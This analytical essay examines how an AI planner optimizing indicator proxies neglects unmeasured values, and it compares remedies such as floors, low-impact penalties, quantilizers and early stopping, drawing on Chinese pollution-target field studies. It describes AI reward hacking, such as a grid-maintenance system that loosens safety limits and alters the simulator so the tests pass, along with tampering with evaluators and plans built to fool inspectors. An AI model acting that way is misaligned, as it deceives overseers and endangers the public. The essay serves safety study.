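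The conclusion does hold for a planner that optimizes only its score. With equal weights on everything checked, the same calculation gives losses of 26%, 76% and 92%. Broad coverage therefore matters most for the kind of planner that should worry the river basin's officials, and much less for a system that has adopted many of people's values.

Wang and Huang propose testing the theory by giving one AI model more and more tools and checking whether its work gets worse in the respects nobody evaluates. They also argue that a single evaluator judging the entire result would not cover every interaction, because one overall score gives the system only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is.

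This reply seems wrong, or at least overstated. True utility is also a single number, and a system that maximized it would neglect nothing. Neglect depends on how many attributes affect the score and at what trade-off rates. Merging thirty indicators into a composite index doesn't reduce coverage to one attribute, though it hides from human readers which of the thirty went down.

### From gaming the measures to degrading them

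In the cases discussed so far, the evaluation itself stays intact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, warns against treating neglect of unmeasured qualities and tampering with the tests as the same problem, because the mechanisms differ. Wang and Huang conjecture that a capable enough system would move from neglect to tampering.

A weak system gains more from doing the work well than from making the work harder to judge. As its capability grows, returns to honest work diminish, and past some threshold it might gain more from making the work harder to judge. Wang and Huang call this the Campbell regime, after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that using an indicator for decisions tends to corrupt it. They also conjecture a *capability trap*, a range in which a more capable system leaves people worse off.

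They haven't proved either conjecture, and they say that a key step is unverified. The conjecture also needs an assumption that isn't in their model. In the model, the system's objective includes credit for everything the evaluation covers, so destroying coverage makes the system do worse on that objective. The missing assumption could be that a confused evaluator gives high marks, which is plausible because people who can't follow a plan may well be impressed by it.

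The same paper makes a milder and more plausible claim that more capable systems produce more complicated work, so a fixed set of checks catches a smaller share of the problems even if the system never tries to hide them. The basin plan, with its several hundred thousand linked decisions, is an example of such work.

People of ordinary ability can corrupt a measure. Holmström describes how managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under daily pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In a simple version of this problem, a worker can raise the measured result either by real work or by manipulation, each with a cost equal to half the square of the effort. The best bonus is then half the value of the real work, because a larger bonus encourages too much manipulation.

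Holmström had met the problem in his first job, as a planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. The company had a model with thousands of variables for deciding which factories to invest in, and he had to collect the data. The factories wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. After some months he advised the company to give up the project. An AI planner that relied on figures from local offices would face the same problem, even if the planner itself were honest.

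### How many bits a safe objective needs

Wang and Huang prove results about neglect. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to tell an extremely capable system about their values to avoid a disaster. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about. Scores computed from wellbeing indicators are nearly always consequentialist.

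In their model, designers fix a proxy before the system learns how the world works. The system then learns everything about the world and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score. Each outcome has a true value between −1 and 1.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the *contemporary value* and the *primordial value*. A robot with random, untrained controls will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The contemporary value is the value of the best such untrained behaviour, roughly that of the world before anyone deploys the AI. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal is much worse, because it has the skill to rearrange the world into something people would hate. The primordial value is the best that designers can expect from maximizing a goal chosen without any information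 about their values, and they expect it to be close to zero.

Their example is an AI system that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This raises both the score and the risk of an enormous blackout. Designers could forbid this method once they had thought of it, but there are too many other ways to raise the score unsafely for them to list.

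The main theorem uses the *attainability* of an outcome, the chance that a capable system trying to produce exactly that outcome could do so, averaged over what the world might turn out to be like. If p is the highest attainability of any outcome, v the safety threshold and q the baseline (the primordial value plus half its standard deviation), a safe proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about what people value:

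(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the total is about 2.3 million bits.

Suppose there are a million boxes of outcomes, and only one box will turn out to be attainable. In each box, 1% of the outcomes are safe, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. For an even chance of a safe result, the outcome that the proxy scores highest in a typical box must be as likely as not to be safe. This takes about 2.33 bits per box, and the proxy needs them for all million boxes because the designers don't know which one will be attainable.

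A page of 3,000 characters holds at most 24,000 bits, at 8 bits per character. At a page each, the definitions of the UN group's 31 indicators could contain no more than 744,000 bits, about a third of the minimum. If the theorem's assumptions held, a planner that maximized this dashboard perfectly would end in catastrophe, even if the dashboard had ten more indicators.

Still, 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than the text of a long novel. The threat depends on attainability being much lower than one in a million. At one in a trillion, the minimum would be 290 gigabytes. For a coding system, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure looks too high, because the bracketed term depends on how hard it is to find any safe outcome, and that is much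 easier than fully describing a particular one. If one outcome in a billion is safe, about thirty bits are enough to pick one out.

### Whether one outcome tells you about another

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. If they were, we could not infer from the badness of a famine in the basin that the same famine a week later would be bad too. Human values are not independent in this way, and this matters a great deal because an indicator works by generalizing. Someone who puts life expectancy on a dashboard is making a claim about countless outcomes at once.

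Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and relax it in part. In their second theorem, outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but knowing one group's value gives no information about another's. The same formula applies, with the attainability of a group replacing that of a single outcome. They argue that this may not help much, because if similar outcomes are possible in the same circumstances, a group is no more attainable than any one of its members, and the minimum does not change.

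The argument depends heavily on that "if". Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Then there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable, and the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. Real outcomes are surely somewhere in between. "Most people in the basin are healthy, free and fed" describes a vast number of situations, and at least some of them are probably attainable whatever happens to rainfall, prices or politics. But a description that broad also covers situations with something badly wrong that it doesn't mention, so the situations it covers don't all have the same value.

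The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable. But people have spent thousands of years shaping the world to their liking, so the situations easiest to reach from today's may be better than a random sample. A system trained on human writing would also start out knowing that famine is bad. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results cover any objective that today's AI companies produce, but the theorem doesn't establish how badly real objectives generalize. It is better read as a warning about what happens if an objective generalizes badly.

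### A weaker search can still help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They model limited capability by penalizing the system for straying from ignorant but harmless behaviour. No matter how few bits the designers can provide, some proxy that fits within them beats the contemporary value when combined with a weak enough search. The result requires only that the best ignorant policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

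To prove it, they build a proxy by adding a large amount of random noise to a small fraction of the true value. A slight push towards higher scores then does a little good on average, because the noise is as likely to favour a good plan as a bad one. The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but leaves open whether a given dashboard is one, how hard a planner can safely push, and whether the gain would be big enough to notice.

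Random noise is also the mildest kind of error a proxy can have. A dashboard that omits free time has a systematic error, because it overrates plans that take away people's evenings. Even weak optimization of that dashboard could do harm if the basin's families were already overworked.

### Plans that merely look good

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described how a search for a plan can go wrong even when people inspect the plan closely before approving it. In his example, a malicious AI can influence the world only by proposing futures, each with honest instructions for bringing it about. It would design a *siren world*, a future that passes every inspection but hides terrible suffering where the inspectors won't look.

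Armstrong then argued that the problem doesn't require a malicious AI. If such a future is possible at all, a wide enough search for futures that pass inspection can find it by accident. He thought the search would more commonly find *marketing worlds*, which are optimised to look good but hide nothing on purpose. People there might constantly smile and praise their lives because that is what the inspectors check. Adding stages of inspection doesn't solve the problem, because if officials filter plans by a summary score, run deeper automatic checks and then read the remaining plans themselves, the search favours whatever passes all three stages.

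A search for the top score can select a fake even if fakes are rarer than good plans. They should be rarer, since being good should be easier than faking it: a fake needs both the bad parts and the machinery to conceal them. But the search doesn't pick a typical plan. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is good and scores 90, one in 10 million is a fake that scores 99, and the rest score less than 90. The best of 10,000 plans is almost certainly good, because the chance that they include a fake is only 0.1%. Among 100 million plans there will be about ten fakes, and one of them will get the top score. If the officials instead picked at random from the plans scoring 90 or more, their chance of getting a fake would be about one in 10,000.

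Armstrong concluded that people should search less widely or accept a good enough plan. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already consider important produce about 33 million possible futures, and he thought a marketing world was unlikely to be among so few. Critics answered that lower standards don't by themselves produce anything people left off the list. A randomly chosen plan that scores 90 may have no more free speech than one that scores 99. But the critics are right only where free speech and the score don't compete, because where they do, gaining the last nine points reduces free speech.

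More indicators help against fakes if they are independent. In the example, three extra checks that each catch nine fakes in ten would leave one fake in 10 billion plans, so a search of 100 million would have a 1% chance of including one. Each check allows a search of about ten times as many plans at the same risk, so a planner that can generate a thousand times as many plans would cancel the benefit of all three.

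## Theoretical remedies: floors, vetoes, limits on change and revised indicators

Three extra checks can make up for a search a thousand times wider only if they fail independently. Separate measures of the same thing rarely fail independently, because they tend to rely on the same registers, interviewers or frightened witnesses.

### Redundancy when measures share errors

Suppose officials average n measures of one thing. All the errors have the same variance, and every pair of them has correlation r. The variance of the averaged error, as a fraction of the variance for a single measure, is

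r + (1 − r)/n

With a correlation of r = 0.5 between measures, averaging four of them leaves 63% of the variance of a single measure, averaging thirty-one leaves 52%, and no number of measures brings it below 50%. Averaging thirty-one of these measures reduces the variance slightly less than averaging two independent ones.

The measures share some of their error, and averaging removes only the part they don't share. In the earlier example of choosing the best of a million plans by a noisy score, averaging thirty-one measures with half-correlated errors raises the winner's average true value from 3.4 to 3.9, still below the 4.3 achieved with four measures whose errors are independent. The averaged score overstates the winner's value by about 2.0, and all but 0.06 of that is shared error. The thirty-one readings would scatter around the same inflated figure, so comparing them wouldn't expose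 the overstatement.

The formula also treats r as fixed, but r describes ordinary plans. In a normal year, the errors in police records, hospital records and household surveys of violence may be largely independent. But all three depend on victims being willing to talk, so a plan that frightens victims lowers all three counts at once. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain options that work like an adversary's strategy, and that a weak search won't reveal them. A trial with a weak planner could therefore make the measures look far more independent than they will be under a strong one.

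Redundancy is still worth having, because it removes ordinary noise and makes crude tampering harder.

### Floors, vetoes and the worst indicator

Officials can also change the scoring rule. A floor rules out any plan that would take an indicator below a fixed level. A veto rules out any plan that would make an indicator worse than it is today. A stricter rule is to put all the indicators on a common scale and score each plan by its worst indicator.

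All three rules restrict the trades that averages allow, such as a year of life for 52 cents in Zimbabwe. Scoring by the worst indicator also limits the harm from wrong weights. In the earlier example, where a and b couldn't add up to more than 10, a planner that maximized a + 2b instead of the true utility, 2a + b, achieved 10 out of a possible 20. If officials had scored it on the lower of a and b, it would have chosen 5 of each and achieved 15, and it would have achieved the same if the true weights had been reversed. If it had still maximized a + 2b but with a floor of 3 under a, it would have achieved 13, because it would have had no reason to raise a above the floor.

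None of these rules protects an omitted attribute. In the 34-attribute world, the planner pushed the omitted attribute to −10 while the other 33 all rose slightly. Its plan therefore meets a floor of 0 on every indicator and lowers none of them, and no other plan gives the worst indicator a higher value. Replacing the sum with any of the three rules does not change the outcome.

Vetoes also block more good plans as the number of indicators grows. If a good plan has a 95% chance of passing each of 31 independent checks on noisy forecasts, it has only a 20% chance of passing them all. Meanwhile, a planner able to influence the forecasts could still get its plans through. Scoring by the worst indicator has a similar flaw. If 31 indicators are truly equal but have independent errors, the lowest reading will on average be about two standard deviations too low. The planner will then spend heavily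 on whatever the statisticians happened to underestimate.

Vetoes are probably more useful when people hold them directly. A fishing village that could block the basin plan might protect things that no indicator tracks, provided the villagers understood what the plan would do to them. They may well not understand this if the plan involves several hundred thousand linked decisions.

### Targets that are good enough

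The planner still maximizes a score under all these rules. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower true utility. The paper proves that when a system can choose any policy, including randomized ones, no imperfect proxy is unhackable, except in trivial cases where the proxy or true utility is the same for every policy. Improving the list of indicators is therefore not enough unless it makes the list complete and correctly weighted. The alternative is to limit how the planner pursues the score.

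The mathematician Jobst Heitzig has suggested giving the system a fixed target instead of asking it to maximize. He uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a news feed that gained revenue and engagement quality but lost diversity and well-being. He argues that with a target of, say, 6, the system would exploit the omitted attributes less and true utility would be much higher.

The numbers from the earlier version of this example support him. Raising revenue and engagement quality from 2 to 3 each meets the target using only spare capacity, and true utility rises from 16 to 18. Maximizing both reduced true utility to 14.1.

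But a plan with revenue and engagement quality at 3 and both other attributes at zero also meets the target. Its true utility is 6, much worse than the maximizer's result. The result therefore depends on who picks among the acceptable plans. A planner that makes as few changes as possible would stop at 18. The officials could choose for themselves, but they turned to indicators because they couldn't judge the plans. If most of the acceptable plans give the planner more control over the basin, a random pick probably will too. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) develops results of this kind for several decision rules, including one that picks at random from the top-scoring options.

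A planner with a minimum target could also build a maximizer to meet it, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this an obvious objection to good-enough targets.

One remedy is an upper limit. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), which Heitzig co-wrote, gives the system a target range for its expected result, such as 6 to 7, or a region when there are several indicators. At each step, the algorithm shifts this range to fit what each available action can deliver, and shrinks it if necessary. If the original target is feasible, the expected result falls within it. The thresholds in Bhutan's index, by contrast, limit the credit for each person, but the planner still maximizes the total. An upper limit removes the planner's reason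 to sacrifice diversity, though the planner still has no reason to preserve it.

### Limits on change

One remedy is to forbid the planner from changing anything the score omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any rise in the proxy is a real gain, provided the proxy values the measured attributes exactly as people would with the omitted ones at that level (Proposition 2). True utility then depends only on the measured attributes, so it equals the proxy.

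Making a planner leave unmeasured attributes alone can reduce true utility very little compared with the best possible outcome. In the 34-attribute world with a resource limit of 68, an unrestrained planner with 33 indicators reached a true utility of 13.9 out of a possible 23.6. If it had to leave the last attribute at 0, it would reach 23.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to get a planner to leave alone something that nobody measures and perhaps nobody has listed.

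Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to solve it with an enormous list of variables. Their AI system maximizes

U = u − μR

where u is success at its task, R is its impact on the world and μ sets how much impact matters. They cap u at a level that isn't too hard to reach, so that no huge success can pay for a huge impact.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes an AI that maximises u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To measure impact, the paper compares the world in which the AI is switched on with one in which it never was. It suggests sending the activation signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, so that the second world is a real possibility. It then sorts possible worlds by the values of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure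 in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. If u can't exceed 1, μ is 10, and switching on the AI raises the probability of some combination from 10% to 60%, the penalty is 5 and no success at the task can make up for it.

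This is a much better use for thousands of indicators than adding them to a score. The variables only limit change, so the planner gains nothing by raising the air pressure in Dhaka, and nobody has to decide which direction is good. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. Each extra variable also makes a loophole harder to find, because a plan has to satisfy all the constraints at once. They admit that an AI which already controlled the world could set every variable to any value it wanted, so the penalty has to stop it from gaining that control.

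They also propose checking whether switching on the AI changes the expected value of any of a large set of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues later developed a related method, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an AI system for changing how well it could pursue various auxiliary goals. The penalty should deter a planner from taking over the police, since controlling the police helps with almost any goal. It is less likely to deter the planner from routing a road through a temple, because that barely affects what the planner can do next.

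*Low impact agency* (2023) identifies three problems for all such methods: choosing the world to compare with, deciding which changes matter, and predicting effects when small causes can have large, chaotic consequences. The basin's officials face a more fundamental problem, because they want a large impact. Adding two years to life expectancy will change school rolls, prices and elections. With a high μ, the planner would propose nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that lowering μ gradually may not be safe, because a million steps could have no effect and the next could skip useful behaviour and produce dangerous behaviour. It is also possible that no value of μ would make the planner both useful and safe.

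They suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty. If the AI only sends a message, for example, the penalty can ignore the message's content and cover everything else the AI does. They accept that this leaves the message itself unsafe. In the basin, the message is the whole plan, so the penalty would ignore the plan's content.

A more promising version exempts only an announcement of success that could also have happened without the AI. Suppose a ministry working alone had one chance in 1,000 of raising incomes by a third. The AI could make that success far more likely, but the result would have to resemble what a very lucky ministry might have achieved. This would exclude most bizarre plans, but also any good plan that no ministry could have found by chance.

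### Revising the indicators

Officials could keep revising the score instead of holding what it omits fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a human replace the proxy or switch off the robot at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a vast amount of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in something measured, so the safest course is to switch it off at once (Proposition 3).

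They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the measured ones. The human then picks the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the true utility gained per unit of resource. Near the present state, any increase in a proxy built from these attributes also raises true utility (Theorem 3), because the freed resources move from attributes with lower sensitivity to those with higher sensitivity.

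In the news feed, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so it starts at 0.25 for both revenue and engagement quality, and at 0.08 for both diversity and well-being. The designers are therefore right to begin with revenue and engagement quality. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop.

Proposition 4 adds a speed limit that keeps the robot within the safe neighbourhood until the human next revises the proxy. The process can still stop before reaching the best state. Proposition 5 combines revision with a limit on change to guarantee that the process reaches the best state. At each step, the robot trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest constant. The proof also makes fairly standard assumptions about compactness and diminishing returns.

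Neth objects that people use proxies because they lack the measurements this requires. Any attribute might need to go into the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them and know how sensitive true utility is to each one. He questions why people who could do that would use a proxy.

His objection rules out the guarantee, but he accepts that changing proxies can sometimes help. People often know roughly what they are short of without measuring it. If families in the basin complain that they never see each other, officials can add free time to the dashboard without knowing exactly how much it is worth.

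Speed is a bigger problem in practice. Some of the UN dashboard's indicators arrive years late, and a planner could do a lot of damage in that time. The basin plan also settles all twenty years at once. Officials could ask for one year at a time, but that wouldn't help much if the first year included a dam, which is hard to undo.

### Stopping early

Neth advises stopping once things seem to be getting worse, which he calls "chill optimization". This depends on people noticing in time. He notes that harm may be delayed, and that people may not be able to tell whether the planner or something else, such as a drought, caused it.

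Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a rule that doesn't require watching true utility. They treat the proxy and the true objective as directions in space and assume that people know the largest possible angle between them. If that angle is 30 degrees, the system may continue as long as it is moving within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction. Beyond that, a true objective 30 degrees away on the far side would be more than 90 degrees from the direction of travel, so it would start to fall. In general, for a maximum angle θ, the system stops when

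proxy gain per unit of distance < sin(θ) × length of the proxy vector

The system first moves straight toward a higher proxy score. Each time it reaches a limit on what is possible, it changes direction and follows that limit, which can take it away from what people want.

The 34-attribute world shows how much this could help. With 33 indicators, the angle between the proxy and true utility is only about 10 degrees. A planner that starts with a resource limit of 68 and climbs by the steepest route would stop once it had used the spare resources, at a true utility of 23.4. With 17 indicators, the angle is 45 degrees, and the planner would stop at 18.7 instead of continuing to −146. Using more indicators and stopping early work well together here, but most of the benefit comes from stopping early.

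Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. The rule gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as going further would reduce the reward under any objective within the permitted angle, even if the true reward would still rise.

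If people underestimate the angle, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule at all. They could estimate it by having experts judge many outcomes directly, but experts can't judge the outcomes of plans they don't understand. The rule also doesn't work for a planner that compares finished plans, because there is no path along which to stop. For such planners, Karwowski and colleagues derive a different objective, which subtracts a penalty for whatever part of the outcome doesn't contribute to the proxy, but this also requires knowing the angle.

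*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reaches a similar result for systems that stay close to a trusted starting policy. If the proxy's maximum error is known at each distance from that policy, limiting the distance limits how much the score can overstate the true value. Finding that maximum for a real evaluator is a separate empirical problem.

### Sampling from good plans

A *quantilizer* does not need such a ceiling. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed starting with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and picking at random from the top 10% by score. No action is then more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted distribution consists of plans officials might make, and one in 10,000 of them would cause a catastrophe, the quantilizer would pick a catastrophic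 plan with a probability of at most one in 1,000.

The guarantee holds however badly the score is designed, and nobody has to list what the score omits. According to MIRI, quantilizing is also optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense.

The drawback is a weaker search. In the bell-curve example, a random plan from the top tenth has an average true value of about 1.2, compared with 3.4 for the best of a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same point about systems that imitate people. A system that takes one sample from the actions of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the distribution it copies.

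It is also unclear where a trusted distribution of basin plans would come from. No ministry has written thousands of them, and a model that imitated officials might imitate them poorly on a task this large. *Embedded Agency* adds that people can always get better scores by sampling from a smaller top fraction, and that shrinking the fraction raises the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer that designs a successor also has no particular reason to make it a quantilizer.

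Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a disaster requires a bad decision in each of three successive years, and officials quantilize each year separately, the probability of the disaster can rise by a factor of 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10). Choosing a whole twenty-year plan at once avoids this, but conflicts with the advice to revise the indicators every year.

### Secret and random weights

Examiners have long discouraged narrow study by keeping the questions secret until the test. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service tests in 1830, so that candidates would have to study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, examine when hiding the criteria also works for pay. They cite American law schools, which responded to a published ranking formula by cutting full-time places to raise median entrance scores and by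 creating jobs for their own graduates.

In their model, a worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer wants both done. If the employer publishes a formula that adds up weighted results, no menu of contracts gets both kinds of worker to do some of each task. The employer can instead announce that a coin toss after the work is finished will decide which task earns more. A worker who dislikes risk will then spread their effort across both tasks to insure against the toss going the wrong way.

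Suppose the harder task takes 20% more effort, and the worker earns 1 per unit on the task the toss selects and nothing on the other. The model gives these results.

| Risk aversion | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A worker who is indifferent to risk ignores the harder task completely. An AI planner that maximizes its expected score poses the same problem, because it is also indifferent to risk and treats random weights exactly like their averages. Forethought has discussed AI systems with diminishing returns to gains, which would be risk-averse and so would respond to the coin toss. An extremely risk-averse planner would maximize its lowest possible score, which has the same problems as scoring by the worst indicator.

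A lottery can still help with an ordinary maximizer if it widens what officials measure. In the 34-attribute world with a limit of 34, suppose officials have a one-in-a-hundred chance of measuring the last attribute and adding it to the score. The planner treats that chance as a guaranteed weight of one-hundredth, and the attribute falls to −4.6 instead of −10. Officials who can't track 3,000 indicators could track 31 and draw a few others at random after the planner submits its plan. This doesn't protect an attribute that nobody can measure.

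Secrecy also has drawbacks. Ederer and colleagues show that employers who keep the formula secret have to compensate workers for the extra risk. Employers do better with a published formula if they know which task the worker finds easier, or if they don't much need both tasks done. When a government keeps its indicators secret, citizens also can't argue about what it is measuring. And a capable planner might work out the secret weights from past decisions.

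### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it protects | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More measures of the same thing | The accuracy of each indicator | Errors stay mostly independent under a strong search | More data collection |
| Floors, vetoes, worst indicator | Measured attributes, from being traded away | The right indicators, levels and scales | Many good plans |
| Good-enough targets | Omitted attributes, from pressure to reach extremes | A safe way to pick among acceptable plans | Gains beyond the target |
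| Limits on change | Omitted attributes, if harm to them disturbs something tracked | A sensible baseline and penalty | Most large improvements |
| Revised indicators | Whatever matters most at the time | People notice shortages, and the planner moves slowly | Constant monitoring and slower progress |
| Early stopping or sampling | Listed and unlisted attributes, up to a known limit | A bound on the proxy's error, or a trusted source of plans | 10–44% of reward in tests of stopping; the best plans when sampling |
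| Secret or random weights | Every attribute that might enter the draw | A risk-averse planner, or a draw that adds new attributes | Public scrutiny |

Limits on change, early stopping and sampling can protect things that nobody thought to list by keeping the planner close to what people already know. This is a serious drawback in a poor river basin, where staying close to the present means leaving many people poor. These methods are probably still worth using for irreversible decisions, such as building a dam or moving a town.

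## Field studies of officials, schools and hospitals given several targets

Holmström and Milgrom predicted that people rewarded for measured work will neglect work that isn't measured. Economists have since tested this on mayors, teachers and hospital managers, usually by comparing a quantity that affected someone's career with one that was recorded but not rewarded. The closest test of adding an indicator to a set of targets comes from China, where the central government promotes local leaders partly on numerical targets and has changed those targets over the years.

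### A river pollutant joins the promotion criteria

Until the mid-2000s, a Chinese provincial leader's career depended mainly on economic growth. Provinces often put polluting factories near the downstream border, where the dirty water became the next province's problem. The Five-Year Plan for 2006 to 2010 then set a binding target for chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the pollution in a water sample. Leaders who missed the target could lose their posts.

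*Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015) compared monitoring stations on provincial borders with stations inside provinces, before and after the change. The American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015) summarizes the results. COD at border stations had averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre, about 70% more than inside provinces. After the change, it fell by about 2 milligrams more at the borders than elsewhere, which closed roughly two-fifths of the gap. The effect was much stronger where leaders were young enough to hope for promotion. Paper mills are the largest industrial source of COD, and new ones opened farther from the border stations than before.

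Mercury, phenol and petroleum are worse for people's health than COD, but they had no target, and their levels at the borders did not improve significantly. Kahn and his co-authors conclude that officials concentrated on COD because it had a target. That is probably right, but neglecting a pollutant is much milder than sacrificing it to meet a target. An earlier version of the study, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (2013), gives averages for all 499 stations.

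| Measure | Average in 2004 | Average in 2010 | Change | Extra improvement at borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COD (the target) | 8.76 | 4.82 | −45% | Yes |
| Biochemical oxygen demand | 7.64 | 3.72 | −51% | None detected |
| Petroleum | 0.17 | 0.06 | −65% | None detected |
| Dissolved oxygen (higher is cleaner) | 7.09 | 7.60 | +7% | Yes |

Across the country, untargeted pollution fell about as fast as targeted pollution. The theorems on omitted attributes predict a worse result because they assume that the planner gains by neglecting those attributes. That assumption need not hold here, since a paper mill can cut its COD without anyone putting more petroleum in the river.

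Dissolved oxygen rose at the borders, which is a separate sign that the clean-up there was real, because more dissolved oxygen means cleaner water. The working paper mistakenly treats the rise as a deterioration. Biochemical oxygen demand, which is even more closely related to COD, shows no clear extra improvement, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 2 milligrams.

The same imprecision makes it hard to rule out harm. The petroleum estimates are consistent with border stations improving relative to the others by half of the 2004 national average by 2010, or worsening by a quarter of it. Comparing border and interior stations also can't detect changes that happened equally at both, so it would miss the harm if the COD target drew inspectors away from mercury everywhere. The falling national averages are some reassurance, but nobody knows how fast they would have fallen without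 the target.

The next Five-Year Plan, in 2011, added targets for some of the neglected chemicals. This is the kind of revision Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, and it took five years. It was also an easy case, because the stations had been recording mercury all along.

### What officials gave up

The same plan set a target for sulphur dioxide, which comes largely from burning coal. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, studied the effects of making emission cuts the main criterion for judging city mayors and Party secretaries. Emissions fell significantly, and so did economic growth. Officials in cities with stricter reduction goals were willing to give up growth to meet them.

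This is how a broader set of targets is supposed to work. Before the change, officials could sacrifice clean air for growth while barely harming their careers, and afterwards they couldn't. The economic loss was real, and whether cleaner air justified it depends on how much people value the air. An older sulphur policy suggests that such losses can last. Chen, Wu and Yun (2025), in *The geography of pollution regulation and productivity*, found that the control zones China set up in 1998 lowered productivity growth over ten years among surviving firms.

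Protecting one thing can also shift the damage to another. China's Land Supervision Bureaus reduced illegal land use, which left local officials with less industrial land to offer while they still had growth targets to meet. According to *Land use supervision and environmental pollution*, officials responded by relaxing environmental enforcement, and total pollution rose. The effect was strongest in cities whose leaders had the most to gain from promotion. In the river basin, a firm limit on how much farmland the plan may use would probably protect the farmland, but it would also give the planner more reason to cut spending on sewage treatment.

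Targets that set only a minimum can also weaken effort once they are met. Chinese cities have had to meet a minimum standard for air quality, while the rewards for growth had no upper limit. Using daily data, Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023) found in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* that air quality got significantly worse once a city was certain to meet its target for the year. Officials had done enough to pass, and further effort on clean air would have reduced growth.

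When a city was certain to miss its target, however, the air tended to improve. A planner that got credit only for reaching the threshold would let the air get worse, because it would get no credit for cleaner air once failure was certain. The officials presumably still had something to lose, such as their superiors' opinion of them. The improvement was smaller in cities under heavy pressure to grow, which fits that explanation.

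### Clean water upstream of the monitor

An indicator can also protect an attribute in one place and miss it a few kilometres away. A river monitoring station detects only pollution from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) therefore compares polluting factories upstream and downstream of 161 stations.

Factories just upstream of a monitoring station emitted 52 to 57% less COD than factories just downstream. They also produced about 24% less from the same labour and capital, mostly because they had bought treatment equipment that adds nothing to output. This productivity gap appeared in 2003, when the central government began to tie officials' promotions to water readings. It extended only about five kilometres from a station and appeared mainly in cities whose Party secretary was young enough to be promoted. Local governments charged the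 upstream factories higher discharge fees, though those factories discharged less.

Water quality improved overall, with the average grade at the stations rising by more than 0.6 on a six-point scale between 2002 and 2007. National COD emissions from industry fell by 27.6% between 2000 and 2007, and factories far from any station contributed to that. The upstream factories also released less wastewater and apparently less ammonia per unit of output, although the national target was mostly about COD. Equipment that removes one pollutant often removes others. However, air emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides were no lower upstream.

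The officials were working with factories that already existed. He and colleagues found no sign that large polluters had moved away from the upstream side by 2007, probably because moving a factory is slow and expensive, but they did find signs of this in later data. An AI system planning a river basin chooses the sites before anyone builds. It could make its water quality forecast look excellent by putting every tannery just below a monitoring station.

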